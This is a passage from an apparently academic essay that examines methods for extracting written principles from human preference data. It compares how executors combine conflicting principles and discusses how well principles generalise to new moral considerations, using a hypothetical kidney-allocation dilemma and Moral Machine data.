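Once the discoverer has proposed its candidates, the original algorithm only selects among them and never rewrites one. Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, identify this as its main weakness, because many candidates are too closely tied to the pair they came from. One principle from their trial runs favoured the answer that engaged with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. (ICAI+, a variant described by Clifford and colleagues, does revise principles that fail.)

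Henneking and Beger's first version prompts the discoverer for more general principles and picks the principle nearest the centre of each cluster instead of drawing one at random. Their second version also groups the pairs before extracting any principles. It compares the two answers in each pair for differences in content, style and sentiment, then shows the discoverer three similar pairs at once, in the hope that a reason common to all three will be general. To check how much the extracted principles contribute, Henneking and Beger gave the executor an irrelevant constitution with principles such as preferring cats to dogs.

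| Data | Original algorithm | First version | Second version | Irrelevant constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial pairs from five known principles (50 test pairs) | 92% | 94% | 93% | 62.5% |
| Pairs with clearly different quality ratings (500) | 71.2% | 73.8% | 76.2% | 46.95% |
| Pairs in which people chose the less harmful answer (500) | 60.65% | 60.55% | 60.75% | 56.6% |

Only the middle row shows a worthwhile improvement. With 50 test pairs, a two-point difference is a single pair, and the three versions are level on the last row. Giving the discoverer each answer's score raised the first version's result on the middle row to 76.8 per cent, slightly more than regrouping achieved. This suggests that recording only which answer won limits the results more than the way the algorithm processes that record.

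Two teams have tried to supply the reasons missing from a record of choices. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model play several characters who debate why a person might have preferred one answer. It derives principles from their competing rationales, and a language model or a decision tree then uses those principles to judge which answer is preferred. On preferences about creative tasks, it predicted people's choices better on average than earlier methods based on principles. Language models also preferred its constitutions, but that is weaker evidence than approval from the people whose choices they summarize. More rationales give the testing step more to choose from, but they are still a model's guesses about what someone was thinking.

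*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) uses the reasons that people wrote down for their choices. One of its examples shows how a conjectured reason can be wrong. A user tells a chatbot, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One answer asks the user to repeat the question in English. The other is longer, says that it does not understand the two odd words and asks for more context. A person preferred the longer answer. A discoverer would probably conclude that the person likes detail, but the written reason was that the first answer seemed snarky and dismissive. Both explanations fit this pair, but they would predict different preferences about a long, rude answer.

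Their method turns each written reason into candidate principles, then clusters and tests them much as before. Half of the final constitution comes instead from a survey in which people described in general terms how AI systems should behave. Bell and colleagues showed 51 people a ten-principle constitution made this way and one made by the original algorithm. Forty-one preferred the new one for themselves, and 43 rated it higher for moral grounding, with 2 against and 6 undecided. Because the new constitution added both the written reasons and the survey, we can't tell from the vote how much the reasons contributed. When another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no clear preference for either constitution's principles.

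### From chatbot answers to moral judgments

Everything so far concerns people's preferences between chatbot answers rather than moral dilemmas. Most of the extracted principles are about length, tone, format and accuracy. A score of 66 per cent on such data is very weak evidence of how well the method would reproduce decisions about kidneys.

The data closest to moral disagreement come from PRISM, a collection of 8,011 conversations in which 1,396 people from varied backgrounds discussed values and controversial subjects, among other things, with 21 language models. *Inverse Constitutional AI* used PRISM to study two groups of people born in different regions. One group liked Mistral 7B's answers unusually well, and the researchers extracted a constitution from 30 pairs in which its members had chosen that model. The other group disliked Llama 2 7B, and the researchers extracted its constitution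 from 80 pairs in which its members had rejected that model. They then tested each constitution on the same pairs they had extracted it from. The first group's constitution reproduced 77 per cent of its choices, compared with 58 per cent without a constitution. For the second group, the figures were 61 and 57 per cent.

The principles were mainly about style, with the first group favouring concise answers and the second often favouring detailed ones. How the pairs were selected may explain this. If the chosen answer always comes from the same model, a principle describing any habit of that model's prose will fit the choices, whatever the conversation was about.

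A broader search of the same collection did find some principles with political content. The researchers generated 400 candidates from a mixture of PRISM and other data, picked out those that might reveal a bias and tested them on 7,490 PRISM pairs. "Select the response that promotes divisive political statements" matched people's choices in only 39 per cent of the pairs it applied to, so people tended to reject such answers. But it applied to just 6.6 per cent of the pairs. The opposite principle, "avoid divisive political statements", would presumably apply about as rarely, so the default 10 per cent limit would have removed it. The limit is meant to remove principles about matters like hot sauce, but it also removes moral considerations that seldom arise, even if they are important when they do.

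Another reason moral content is scarce in such data, according to Bell and colleagues, is that developers have already trained chatbots to avoid vile or unethical answers, so the two answers in a pair seldom differ ethically. The researchers found words related to fairness in 0.7 per cent of the reasons people gave for preferring an answer in one large collection, compared with 11.5 per cent of the general statements in PRISM's survey. For safety, the figures were 2.5 and 10.7 per cent. A method that studies people's choices between two acceptable answers will therefore not find what they say they value.

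Data on harmful requests avoid this problem, because people wrote the requests to provoke bad behaviour and then chose the less harmful answer. *Inverse Constitutional AI* extracted constitutions from 100 such pairs, and all of them included principles against promoting illegal actions. A small version of GPT-4o reproduced 1,000 further choices better with these constitutions than without one. In Henneking and Beger's table, however, the extracted principles were only four points better than the irrelevant constitution about cats and dogs on choices of this kind. They note that the two answers often differ very subtly, and that even people struggle to tell which one was preferred.

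Early work on moral judgments mostly did not extract principles. Delphi learned directly from judgments and produced no readable constitution. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, it was more robust to small changes of context than earlier models, though its judgments came mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States. The same survey describes a set of cases about when it is acceptable to break a rule. A language model predicted people's judgments of these cases better when it first wrote out its reasoning step by step, but it reasoned about each case separately, without having to make its reasoning consistent across cases. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) comes closer to extraction, since it combines probabilistic clustering with language models to learn interpretable moral contexts from human data, but a context still has to be turned into a principle before it can favour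 one option over another.

Simple dilemmas may suit the method better than chatbot answers do, because two answers can differ in hundreds of ways, many of them stylistic, while patients A and B differ in three. The annotator can determine who has waited longer by comparing two numbers, but deciding which of two answers is more engaging takes judgment. That advantage would shrink with dilemmas told in ordinary prose, where "dependants" might appear as a sister who relies on the patient for lifts to work.

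## What happens when principles conflict

In the kidney example, the constitution's principles on waiting time and dependants favour patient B, while its principle on years of life gained favours patient A. Each principle is easy to understand, but together they don't determine who gets the kidney. The executor has to decide, and sensible executors can pick different patients.

A majority count gives every principle one vote, so patient B wins two to one. A ranking uses only the most important principle that applies, so patient A wins if years of life rank first. A language model given the constitution may pick either patient.

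The hospital's invented record also doesn't give a clear order for ranking the principles. Years of life comes first on right votes minus wrong votes. Accuracy is the share of right votes among the pairs a principle applies to. On that measure, years of life (60 of 90) and dependants (40 of 60) tie at two-thirds, so who gets the kidney depends on how somebody breaks the tie.

Because votes leave out amounts, counting and ranking both treat A's ten extra years of life the same as one extra year. If A stood to gain 40 years instead of 20, the weights used earlier would raise A's score from 2.4 to 4.4 while B's stayed at 2.5, and the probability of choosing A would rise from 0.475 to 0.87. The majority count would still pick B, even if B had waited only a day longer than A. The ranking has the opposite fault, since it would pick A for one extra month of life however long B had waited.

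Psychologists study the same two rules, which they call tallying and take-the-best, as models of how people choose. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) contrasts both with weighted addition, which uses the size of each difference as well as its direction. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) notes that ignoring size has an advantage, because neither one very large difference nor a change of scale can sway a tally. For example, the votes stay the same whether the hospital records waiting time in months or years.

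### Five executors for the same constitution

Clifford and colleagues measured how much the choice of executor matters. They used people's choices between chatbot answers, rather than judgments about moral dilemmas, from AlpacaEval, PRISM and Chatbot Arena, which collects choices from the public. They paired each dataset with six language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat), for eighteen set-ups in all.

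In each set-up, the discoverer proposed principles and the annotator voted on the training pairs. The researchers then built a constitution of 30 principles, each time adding the one that most improved a majority count on those pairs. They gave this constitution to five executors and compared their verdicts on held-out pairs. The language-model executor read the constitution and both answers, then chose the better one. The majority count added up the annotator's votes, and the ranking followed whichever applicable principle had been most accurate in training. The researchers trained the other two executors on the votes. One was a decision tree, and the other was LightGBM, which adds up the results of many small trees.

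They did this once with principles from the original algorithm and once with principles from ICAI+, their refined version. ICAI+ tests each candidate principle on up to 100 labelled pairs and drops it if it rarely applies or if its accuracy falls below a threshold, usually 55 per cent. If a candidate does only slightly better than that, the discoverer sees some pairs the candidate got right and some it got wrong, then rewrites it. One original principle favours answers with more specific hashtags, while a refined one favours concrete details unless the user wants a short answer.

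An exception of this kind can settle a conflict in advance. The principle "Favour the patient who would gain more years of life, unless the other has waited at least three years longer" would produce a vote for B.

| Executor | Accuracy, original principles | Accuracy, refined principles | Agreement with language model, original | Agreement with language model, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 64.5% | 65.5% | | |
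| Majority count | 60.7% | 64.6% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Ranking | 60.1% | 62.5% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| LightGBM | 61.3% | 64.6% | 72.8% | 76.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% | 67.3% | 74.8% |

These are averages over the eighteen set-ups, with margins of error of two to three points for accuracy and four to six for agreement. (The paper's abstract gives 66 and 67 per cent for the refined majority count and language model, but its results tables give 64.6 and 65.5.)

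The executor affects the choices more than the accuracy figures show. With the original principles, the language model and the majority count were less than four points apart in accuracy, yet they chose different answers in 26.6 per cent of pairs. When they disagreed, exactly one of them matched the person's choice, so the language model alone was right in 15.2 per cent of all pairs and the count alone in 11.4 per cent. With the refined principles, they still disagreed on more than a fifth of the pairs, and each was right in about half of those.

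Refinement seems to have helped the majority count mainly by increasing the number of votes per pair. In sixteen of the eighteen set-ups, the median original principle applied to fewer than 10 per cent of the training pairs. On average, a constitution of 30 original principles produced only about four votes per pair, compared with about fifteen after refinement. With only four or so votes, one odd principle can decide the result. The language model can base its choice on more than the principles, because it reads the answers themselves and is instructed to choose the better one overall. Clifford and colleagues therefore attribute some of its accuracy to its own preferences rather than to the constitution.

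Part of the gap also came from how the researchers chose the principles. The majority count scored 69.5 per cent on the training pairs but only 60.7 on new ones, which suggests that the selection had fitted chance patterns in the training data. In a separate comparison, they chose principles by right votes minus wrong votes instead, and the language model's lead on new pairs shrank from 3.0 points to 1.4.

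After refinement, the majority count beat the language model in seven of the eighteen set-ups. The language model's two largest leads, 9.4 and 7.0 points, both came with GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six models. Without GPT-5.4-nano, the two methods are equally accurate on average. Using a simple count therefore need not reduce accuracy, provided that the principles apply often enough and the annotator is competent.

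*From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports a compatible result for language models that judge answers against a list of criteria. When the criteria and the judgments on them were held fixed, changing how they were weighted or combined did not consistently improve accuracy. These average results are reassuring to someone who wants to predict a thousand choices, but less so to patient B, who may get the kidney from one executor and lose it to another with the same average accuracy.

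### Different votes from the same principle

Executors can only combine the votes they get, and annotators applying the same principle often vote differently. Clifford and colleagues took ten original and ten refined principles from each discoverer and had all six models apply them. When two models both thought an original principle applied, they voted the same way 72.2 per cent of the time. For refined principles, the figure was 73.0 per cent, which the paper's introduction mistakenly gives for the original ones. When a single model applied the original principles more than once, its votes matched 80.5 per cent of the time.

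Most of the disagreement between models seems to come from each model's inconsistency with itself. Two models differ on about 28 votes in a hundred, and a single model differs from itself on about 20, even at the setting meant to make its answers as repeatable as possible. The researchers reasonably take the gap between 72.2 per cent agreement across models and 80.5 per cent within a model as a sign that models interpret the same words differently. But GPT-5.4-nano, which agreed with every other model 65 to 67 per cent of the time, pulled the average across models down. The better models agreed with each other nearly as often as a model agreed with itself, and DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and GPT-4o reached 79.9 per cent.

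Some of the instability may come from the annotator's instructions to be decisive and to pick an answer even when uncertain. A near-tie therefore produced a vote that could easily have gone the other way. "Has waited longer" would probably cause far less trouble.

### Why small trees turn into rankings

The decision tree was the least accurate executor, and Clifford and colleagues proved a result that helps explain why. A tree checks one vote at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives a verdict. If d principles each vote for A or B, and d is odd, a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to reproduce the majority vote exactly.

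We can prove this by counting patterns of votes. A leaf can give the verdict A only after the tree has found (d+1)/2 votes for A, because with fewer, B would win if it got all the unchecked votes. At most (d−1)/2 votes remain unchecked, so a single leaf covers at most 2^((d−1)/2) patterns. A has the majority in half of the 2^d patterns, which is 2^(d−1). Dividing 2^(d−1) by 2^((d−1)/2) gives the minimum number of leaves.

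A decision tree can take a majority count of three principles with six leaves, but for 31 principles it needs at least 32,768, and the study's training sets held at most 800 pairs. A tree can represent a ranking of 31 principles with only 63 leaves, even if some principles don't apply. A tree small enough to read, or to learn from a few hundred pairs, therefore tends to become a ranking. The results fit this explanation. The tree trained on refined principles agreed with the ranking on 95.5 per cent of held-out pairs and with the majority count on 83.7 per cent.

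The proof covers only exact reproduction, and a small tree can still agree with the majority most of the time. LightGBM adds up the outputs of many trees, which lets it approximate a count. It agreed with the majority count on 89.9 per cent of pairs and was as accurate as the count.

### A majority count is a weight model

A majority count looks like an alternative to a weight model, but it is a weight model whose features are votes. To see this, record a vote for A as +1, a vote for B as −1 and "not applicable" as 0. Then give every vote a weight of 1 and add them up:

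score = 1 × (+1) + 1 × (−1) + 1 × (−1) = −1

The score is below zero, so B wins. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) defines tallying this way, as a linear rule in which every weight is 1 or −1.

A ranking of principles is also a weight model, one in which each weight is larger than all the later ones combined, so the lower principles can never outvote a higher one. If the weights are 4 for years of life, 2 for waiting and 1 for dependants, and only years of life favours A, the score is 4 − 2 − 1 = +1, and A wins. Weights like these always reproduce a strict priority exactly when the principles cast votes, because a vote never counts for more than one. A model that weights the actual numbers of years and dependants can reproduce it only while those numbers stay within limits.

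Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) proved in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* that a fitted model becomes tallying or take-the-best when it starts from an assumption about the weights so strong that no data can change it. Weakening the assumption produces models between these rules and ordinary regression, and these intermediate models performed better. This suggests that a hospital should treat equal weights as a starting point and let people's choices adjust them.

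According to *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026), language-model judges that work from a list of criteria typically give every criterion the same weight. Equal weighting is not neutral. In the kidney example, it makes B's one dependant count for exactly as much as A's ten extra years of life. It also favours whatever the constitution mentions most often. If the discoverer added "favour the patient who has spent longer on dialysis", waiting time would in effect count twice. Merging similar principles therefore also affects the weights.

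### How language models settle conflicts

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models handle conflicting criteria. Each model received a finished table showing which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, so it had nothing to interpret. It had to pick a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If the criteria conflicted, it had to reply that there was no winner, and the instructions expressly banned majority voting.

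Six models working without step-by-step reasoning made no mistakes when the criteria didn't conflict. When the criteria did conflict, the models still picked a winner in 9 to 81 per cent of 1,345 cases, depending on the model. Pan and colleagues then swapped the order of the two answers. In 577 instances a model picked the same answer in both orders, and it was always the one the banned majority vote would have chosen. Other choices depended on the order. When the criteria split evenly, four of the models sometimes still picked a winner, always the answer shown first.

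Models that reasoned step by step did far better, breaking the rule twice in 9,720 judgments. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, had to read the answers themselves and still never broke the rule in 400 conflicts. But when the researchers gave it neither the rule nor a trade-off, it picked a winner in 176 of those conflicts, and in 119 of them it did not state the trade-off it had made.

A written rule for conflicts therefore helps, at least with recent models. But the rule in these experiments was to withhold a verdict, and a hospital with one kidney and two patients has to choose between them. It would need to write down how to trade off the principles, such as by ranking them or giving each a weight. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) proposes something similar for judging chatbot answers, using an explicit program to combine the criteria.

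### Leaving conflicts to judgment

Defenders of written principles can reply that people's own principles also leave conflicts to judgment. Ross's duties are an example, and Rawls called views of this kind intuitionist, as Williams (1995) notes in *What does intuitionism imply?*. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) extends the point to the principles developers use to train AI systems. Principles such as "avoid harm" do not specify trade-offs for borderline cases, so whoever compares two answers has to judge which principle takes priority.

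The reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks a list of principles is worthless unless it settles every case, but it doesn't show that a language model's judgment can replace that of the people whose verdicts the constitution summarizes. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, found that the model's judgment and people's judgment differ. They had GPT-4o apply 21 principles to pairs of chatbot answers from two safety datasets, and the principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of pairs. They then estimated a priority weight for each principle from the human choices in those pairs. The formula that a weight model uses also converts the difference between two priority weights into the probability that people side with one principle over the other.

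No principle prevailed in every conflict, so a strict ranking doesn't fit the combined human choices. The data come from many people, though, and some of them may have had strict rankings of their own. Buyl and colleagues estimated GPT-4o's priorities from its choices in the same way. Its order differed from people's for 35 per cent of the pairs of principles in one dataset and 25 per cent in the other. In the first dataset, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, while GPT-4o and two other leading models of the time mostly put democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views at the top.

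Replacing one person's judgments with other people's can lead to errors even when no principles conflict. In data used by Pan and colleagues, four people compared the same two answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also picked an overall winner. When a person's own ratings favoured one answer without any conflict, that answer differed from their overall choice only 0.6 per cent of the time. Using the average of the other three people's ratings instead raised the mismatch rate to 28.8 per cent for the same 2,707 choices.

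Even a simple count of people's own ratings predicts their overall choices well. In another dataset, Pan and colleagues looked at cases in which three of a person's four ratings favoured one answer and the fourth favoured the other. Among the 723 cases with a clear overall winner, the person sided with the three in all but 28. People may have adjusted their ratings to suit an overall choice they had already made, so counting probably predicts less well than this result implies. Still, the contrast suggests that whose ratings an executor counts matters more than how it counts them.

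People's judgments about moral conflicts can also be systematic. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) gave people a wartime dilemma that set civilians' lives against soldiers' lives. Participants could compromise by sacrificing some of the civilians to save more of the soldiers, and many did. Their judgments also passed a demanding test of consistency, which roughly rules out circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The psychologist Joshua Greene replied that his rival theory of moral judgment allows for compromises too. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) argue in *Reply to Greene* that his theory cannot explain compromises this consistent.

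Compromises like these depend on how many civilians would die and how many soldiers would live. Votes for "save more soldiers" or "spare civilians" don't include those numbers, so a majority count cannot reproduce the trade-off, even if people make it consistently.

The hospital's record contains similar information. In some of its 100 pairs, one patient would gain more years of life and the other has waited longer, so people's choices show how they traded years gained against time waited. A weight model estimates that trade-off, while a plain list of principles omits it, so the executor must supply its own. The reply applies only to conflicts that people themselves leave open, so it doesn't justify a constitution in leaving open those that their verdicts have already settled.

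## Dilemmas that contain a new kind of consideration

Nearly every new dilemma differs from the earlier ones, and some differences are much harder to handle than others. The easiest is a new value of a known feature. Suppose nobody in the hospital's record stood to gain more than 30 years of life, and patient A now stands to gain 40. The weight model weights each year beyond 30 the same as the others and again gives A a probability of 0.87. The prediction depends on this equal weighting, but the earlier choices can't show whether a thirty-fifth year counts for as much as a fifth.

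Some dilemmas are new only because they combine known features for the first time. The record may include patients with three dependants and patients who have waited ten years, but nobody with both. A plain weight model adds 1.5 points for the dependants to 2.0 for the wait, which is right only if neither fact changes the importance of the other. New combinations are very common. The Moral Machine website produced millions of different dilemmas from twenty types of character, a few crossing signals and the position of the car.

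A's earlier donation is a new kind of consideration because no earlier case mentioned donations. Whether a consideration counts as new in this sense depends on how the hospital recorded its cases. If it already had a column for "services to other patients" and had given blood donors a 1, a kidney donation might only be a new value of that feature.

### Why a weight model misses the donation

The donation cannot change a weight model's verdict, because the fitted model computes P(A) only from what the hospital records about the two patients. The hospital records years gained, years waited and dependants. Suppose two cases are alike except that A once donated a kidney in one and never did in the other. The recorded values are the same in both: 20, 2 and 0 for A, and 10, 5 and 1 for B. A therefore has 2.4 points, B has 2.5, and P(A) is 0.475 in both cases.

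The proof doesn't require the model to add anything up, so it also covers learned curves, interactions, decision trees and any other model that uses the same record. More judgments of the same sort would not help, since they would change f but not x.

The proof also covers a language model that receives only the six numbers. Written principles can take the donation into account only if the case description includes it. Their practical advantage is that a language model can use an extra sentence immediately, while a weight model needs a new column and new judgments.

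Adding a column for the new feature is not enough to determine its weight. If no earlier patient had donated, the feature is zero for everybody in the record, so its weight has no effect on predictions about the earlier cases. A weight of 3 fits those cases exactly as well as a weight of −3, but for the new case a weight of 3 makes P(A) 0.95 and a weight of −3 makes it 0.04. Only judgments on cases in which donation varies can narrow down the weight. If 80 per cent of people making such judgments would give the kidney to A, the weight would have to be about 1.5, equivalent to fifteen years of life gained.

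The problem is hard to detect from reconstruction accuracy. If former donors appear in one pair out of a hundred, a model could get all of those pairs wrong and lose only one percentage point.

### Finding missing features afterwards

Designers can look for features they left out by studying a model's mistakes. The obvious way is to list the cases where the predictions are furthest from what people chose, but in a very large dataset many of the worst misses come from noise. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, express the difficulty in a formula:

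average (data − model)² = average (truth − model)² + noise variance

Here "truth" is the underlying pattern in people's choices, and only the gap between it and the model is worth studying. The researchers train a neural network, a flexible model that can learn its own combinations of the inputs, and compare the simple model's predictions with the network's instead of with the raw data. This replaces the noise term with the network's own errors and a term for how those errors correlate with the simple model's, both of which shrink as the network learns from more data. They call the method scientific regret minimization because it counts only the mistakes that a better model could have avoided.

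They tried it on 15,226,477 Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians. The simple model had 22 weights: one for each of the twenty types of character, a penalty for swerving and one for crossing illegally. The network had more than 3,000 parameters and 42 inputs: twenty for the characters on each side, one for the car's position and one for the crossing signal.

With few choices to learn from, the simple model predicted well and the network predicted badly. As the researchers added data, the simple model hardly improved, while the network kept improving and eventually overtook it. In an earlier version of the work, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019), the network levelled off only above about 100,000 choices, by which point it was ahead. A hospital with a few hundred judgments could not train a network good enough to reveal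 flaws in its weight model.

One dilemma shows why the raw errors are a poor guide. A car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and swerving would kill a dog and three cats instead. In the data, more than 99 per cent of 649 participants let the four people die. The simple model had predicted about 12 per cent, its largest error. But in 44 very similar dilemmas, only 11 to 26 per cent of participants let the people die. The result was probably a fault in the data, and adding a feature to explain it would have made the model worse.

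Many of the largest gaps between the simple model and the network involved a person crossing illegally and an animal crossing legally. In the earlier version of the study, 78 per cent of participants chose to swerve into a cat to save a pregnant woman who was crossing illegally in front of the car. The simple model predicted 41 per cent and the network 80 per cent. The simple model had added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for illegal crossing, and the total exceeded the difference in value it assigned to a woman and a cat. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths therefore added a feature for any choice between humans and animals, so that the model could favour the humans whatever the crossing signal showed.

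They went through this process four times. They first added six contrasts: humans against animals, old against young, more lives against fewer, male against female, fat against fit, and high status against low. They then added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and finally combinations of these contrasts with the crossing signal and the position of the car.

| Model | Accuracy on held-out dilemmas |
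|---|---|
| Weights for the twenty characters only | 71.9% |
| With penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The models had not been fitted to the held-out dilemmas, so the table mostly measures success on new combinations. The simple model eventually matched the network, but by then it had grown to about 210 weights. A more automatic search did worse. It began with all pairs and triples of the original features, discarded those that made no clear difference, and ended with 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8 per cent. "Humans against animals" depends on all twenty characters at once, so no pair or triple can express it.

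That work raised average accuracy by only 1.2 points, even though some predictions had been wrong by nearly 40. A consideration can matter a lot in the cases where it arises and still have little effect on average accuracy.

Patterns found by searching a large dataset may be accidents, so Agrawal and colleagues preregistered predictions about three of them and tested them in new experiments with 2,086 people. The first pattern was that people favour humans over animals less strongly when the human is a criminal. The experiment confirmed this in all eighteen comparisons. For example, when the car was heading for a person crossing legally, 89 per cent of participants saved an ordinary man rather than a dog, but only 65 per cent saved a criminal.

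Another pattern involved pedestrians whom participants valued less, such as men compared with women and large people compared with athletes. When there was no crossing signal, participants treated a man in the car's path almost as if he were crossing illegally, but gave a woman in the same position the benefit of the doubt. Fourteen per cent saved the man, whereas 25 per cent would have done so if participants had treated the missing signal as halfway between legal and illegal. All eight predictions about this pattern held.

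The evidence for the remaining pattern is weaker. In the Moral Machine data, people seemed to excuse children for crossing illegally unless an adult was with them. The researchers found a difference in three of the four comparisons where they predicted one, and no difference in seven of the eight where they predicted none. In the original data, people saved illegally crossing boys in the car's path 64 per cent of the time when the boys were alone and 52 per cent when an adult was with them. But the preprint's table for the new experiment has 64 per cent alone and 71 per cent with an adult, the opposite of the pattern described in the text. The column labels may have been swapped, but as printed the table does not support the claim.

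Every feature that the researchers added is a function of the network's 42 inputs, so the proof about identical records applies to the network as well as to the simple model. The method can therefore find new combinations of recorded facts, but it can't find facts missing from the record. This did no harm in the Moral Machine study, because the 42 inputs specify each dilemma completely, but no record covers a real patient's full history.

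Later work reduces the labour but not this limit. *Centaur* (2024) describes a general model of human behaviour that can replace a purpose-built network as the reference, even for an experiment with fewer than a hundred participants. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model to revise the simple model. Both papers used a task about choosing between options with several attributes, not moral dilemmas.

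### Whether general words reach further

Supporters of written principles can argue that principles use general terms, such as "sacrifice", "need" and "harm", and that such terms cover facts nobody listed in advance. If both claims are true, principles extend to new kinds of consideration without anyone adding a column or collecting new judgments.

Both premises have some merit, but the argument looks different when we apply it to particular principles. The table uses the hypothetical hospital record of 100 pairs, in which no patient had ever donated an organ.

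| Principle | Vote before anyone mentions the donation | Vote afterwards | Support from the 100 earlier pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the patient who has waited longest | B | B | Right in 57 of 90 |
| Favour those who have made sacrifices for others | Not applicable | A | None |
| Favour the patient with the stronger claim | Depends on the annotator | Depends on the annotator | Depends on the annotator |

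The hospital's constitution has three principles, on waiting, years of life and dependants. They use general words, but none of them concerns donations. A majority count of the three therefore gives the kidney to B by two votes to one, with or without the donation, repeating the weight model's mistake. A language-model executor that reads the whole case might notice the donation and choose A, but then something other than the constitution would have changed the verdict.

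The principle about sacrifice does cover the donation, and it is the kind of principle that supporters of the argument have in mind, but it would not get into the constitution. The discoverer proposes principles to explain particular choices, and nothing in a choice between six numbers suggests that anyone made a sacrifice. Even if the discoverer proposed the principle, the annotator would answer "not applicable" on all 100 pairs. The original algorithm would then discard it for applying to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs. ICAI+ has a lower minimum, 2 or 4 per cent depending on the model and dataset, but it would discard the principle too. These minimums are meant to keep out unsupported principles, but they also exclude principles that would have covered the new consideration.

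"Favour those who have made sacrifices for others" could survive by accident if an annotator decided that raising children is such a sacrifice and voted for whichever patient has dependants. It would then have the same record as the principle on dependants, 40 right and 20 wrong, and could replace it. But the choices would support the new principle only where it covers dependants. They contain no evidence that people value organ donation, so the extension to donors would come entirely from the word "sacrifices". In the new case, both patients would have made a sacrifice, so the principle might no longer favour A.

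The argument would be stronger with a more varied record. Suppose some earlier patients had been injured while rescuing a stranger, others had given up work to nurse a relative, and people tended to favour both. "Favour those who have made sacrifices for others" would then be a reasonable summary of those choices, and it would naturally extend to someone who had donated a kidney. A weight model with one column for rescuers and another for carers would give a donor no extra priority unless its designer had combined the columns under a broader heading. The principle has an advantage here because the earlier judgments support the general term "sacrifices", which also covers the donation.

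That support is still limited. People who favour rescuers and carers may do so because those patients lost their health or income, and they might not favour a donor who recovered fully and lost no income. The principle "Favour those who have suffered for others" would fit the earlier choices equally well but might not cover the donor, so those choices don't determine which principle to apply here.

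The principle "Favour the patient with the stronger claim" applies to every pair of patients, but it doesn't specify what makes a claim strong, so the annotator must decide. It could easily pass the algorithm's tests, because it always applies and an annotator with conventional opinions would often agree with people's choices. Clifford and colleagues found that the original algorithm often produces principles that are either so narrow that they hardly ever apply or so vague that they leave the important decisions to the executor.

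The argument therefore also depends on the premise that the earlier judgments support the general term in the sense that covers the new fact. This premise may be true when the new fact resembles earlier ones in a way that people care about. It is false in the kidney example as it stands, and a language model that favours the donor there relies on something it learned elsewhere.

### Facts that count in both directions

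Even if the constitution contains the principle about sacrifice, and everybody agrees that donating a kidney is a sacrifice, the philosopher Jonathan Dancy would object to applying the principle automatically. According to his holism about reasons, a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to them. If it turns out that the friend stole the book from a library, Dancy thinks this reason disappears rather than being outweighed by a stronger one. He gives a similar example about evidence. That something looks red is usually a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe it is blue.

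Dancy goes further than Ross, who holds that an outweighed promise still counts. In the kidney example, A's donation would normally count in A's favor. But if A had hidden a serious infection from the surgeons and the recipient had caught it, the donation would count against A.

Holism is awkward for a weight model because a weight has only one sign. If a past donation is worth 1.5 points, A gets 1.5 points whatever the circumstances. The designer can add an interaction that reverses the effect for donors who concealed an infection, but someone must first record which donors did so. People's judgments do sometimes depend on context in roughly this way. For example, people prefer humans over animals less strongly when the human is a criminal. This doesn't prove that Dancy is right, because it shows only how people judge, not what the reasons really are. But a model meant to predict judgments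 still has to handle such cases.

Generalists, who think morality does rest on principles, have a good reply. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that holism is compatible with general principles, because a principle can state the conditions under which a fact counts. For example, "A past donation counts in a patient's favour unless the patient deceived the surgeons" is a general principle that makes the donation's importance depend on context. Other generalists look for a more basic consideration that always counts the same way. They would say that the generosity behind A's donation counted in A's favour, rather than the donation itself, and that the deceitful donor was not generous in the relevant way.

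I think the reply shows that context alone is no reason to give up on principles, though it doesn't show that anyone can write them down in full. It is less helpful for a method that has to extract its principles from verdicts. The verdicts can support an exception only if some of the earlier cases contained it, and a deceitful donor is at least as unlikely to appear in the hospital's record as an honest one. Replacing "donation" with "generosity" shortens the principle but leaves the interpreting model to decide which donors were generous.

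Written principles are easier to amend once somebody has thought of an exception, because adding it takes a single clause, whereas a weight model needs another feature and enough judgments to estimate its weight.

### Unseen scenarios

Studies of language models often report success on unseen moral scenarios, which is not the same as success with new kinds of consideration. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to decide according to one of three moral theories. In utilitarianism, the right action is the one that does the most good. In deontology, it depends on obligations and prohibitions, and in virtue ethics, it is what a person of good character would do.

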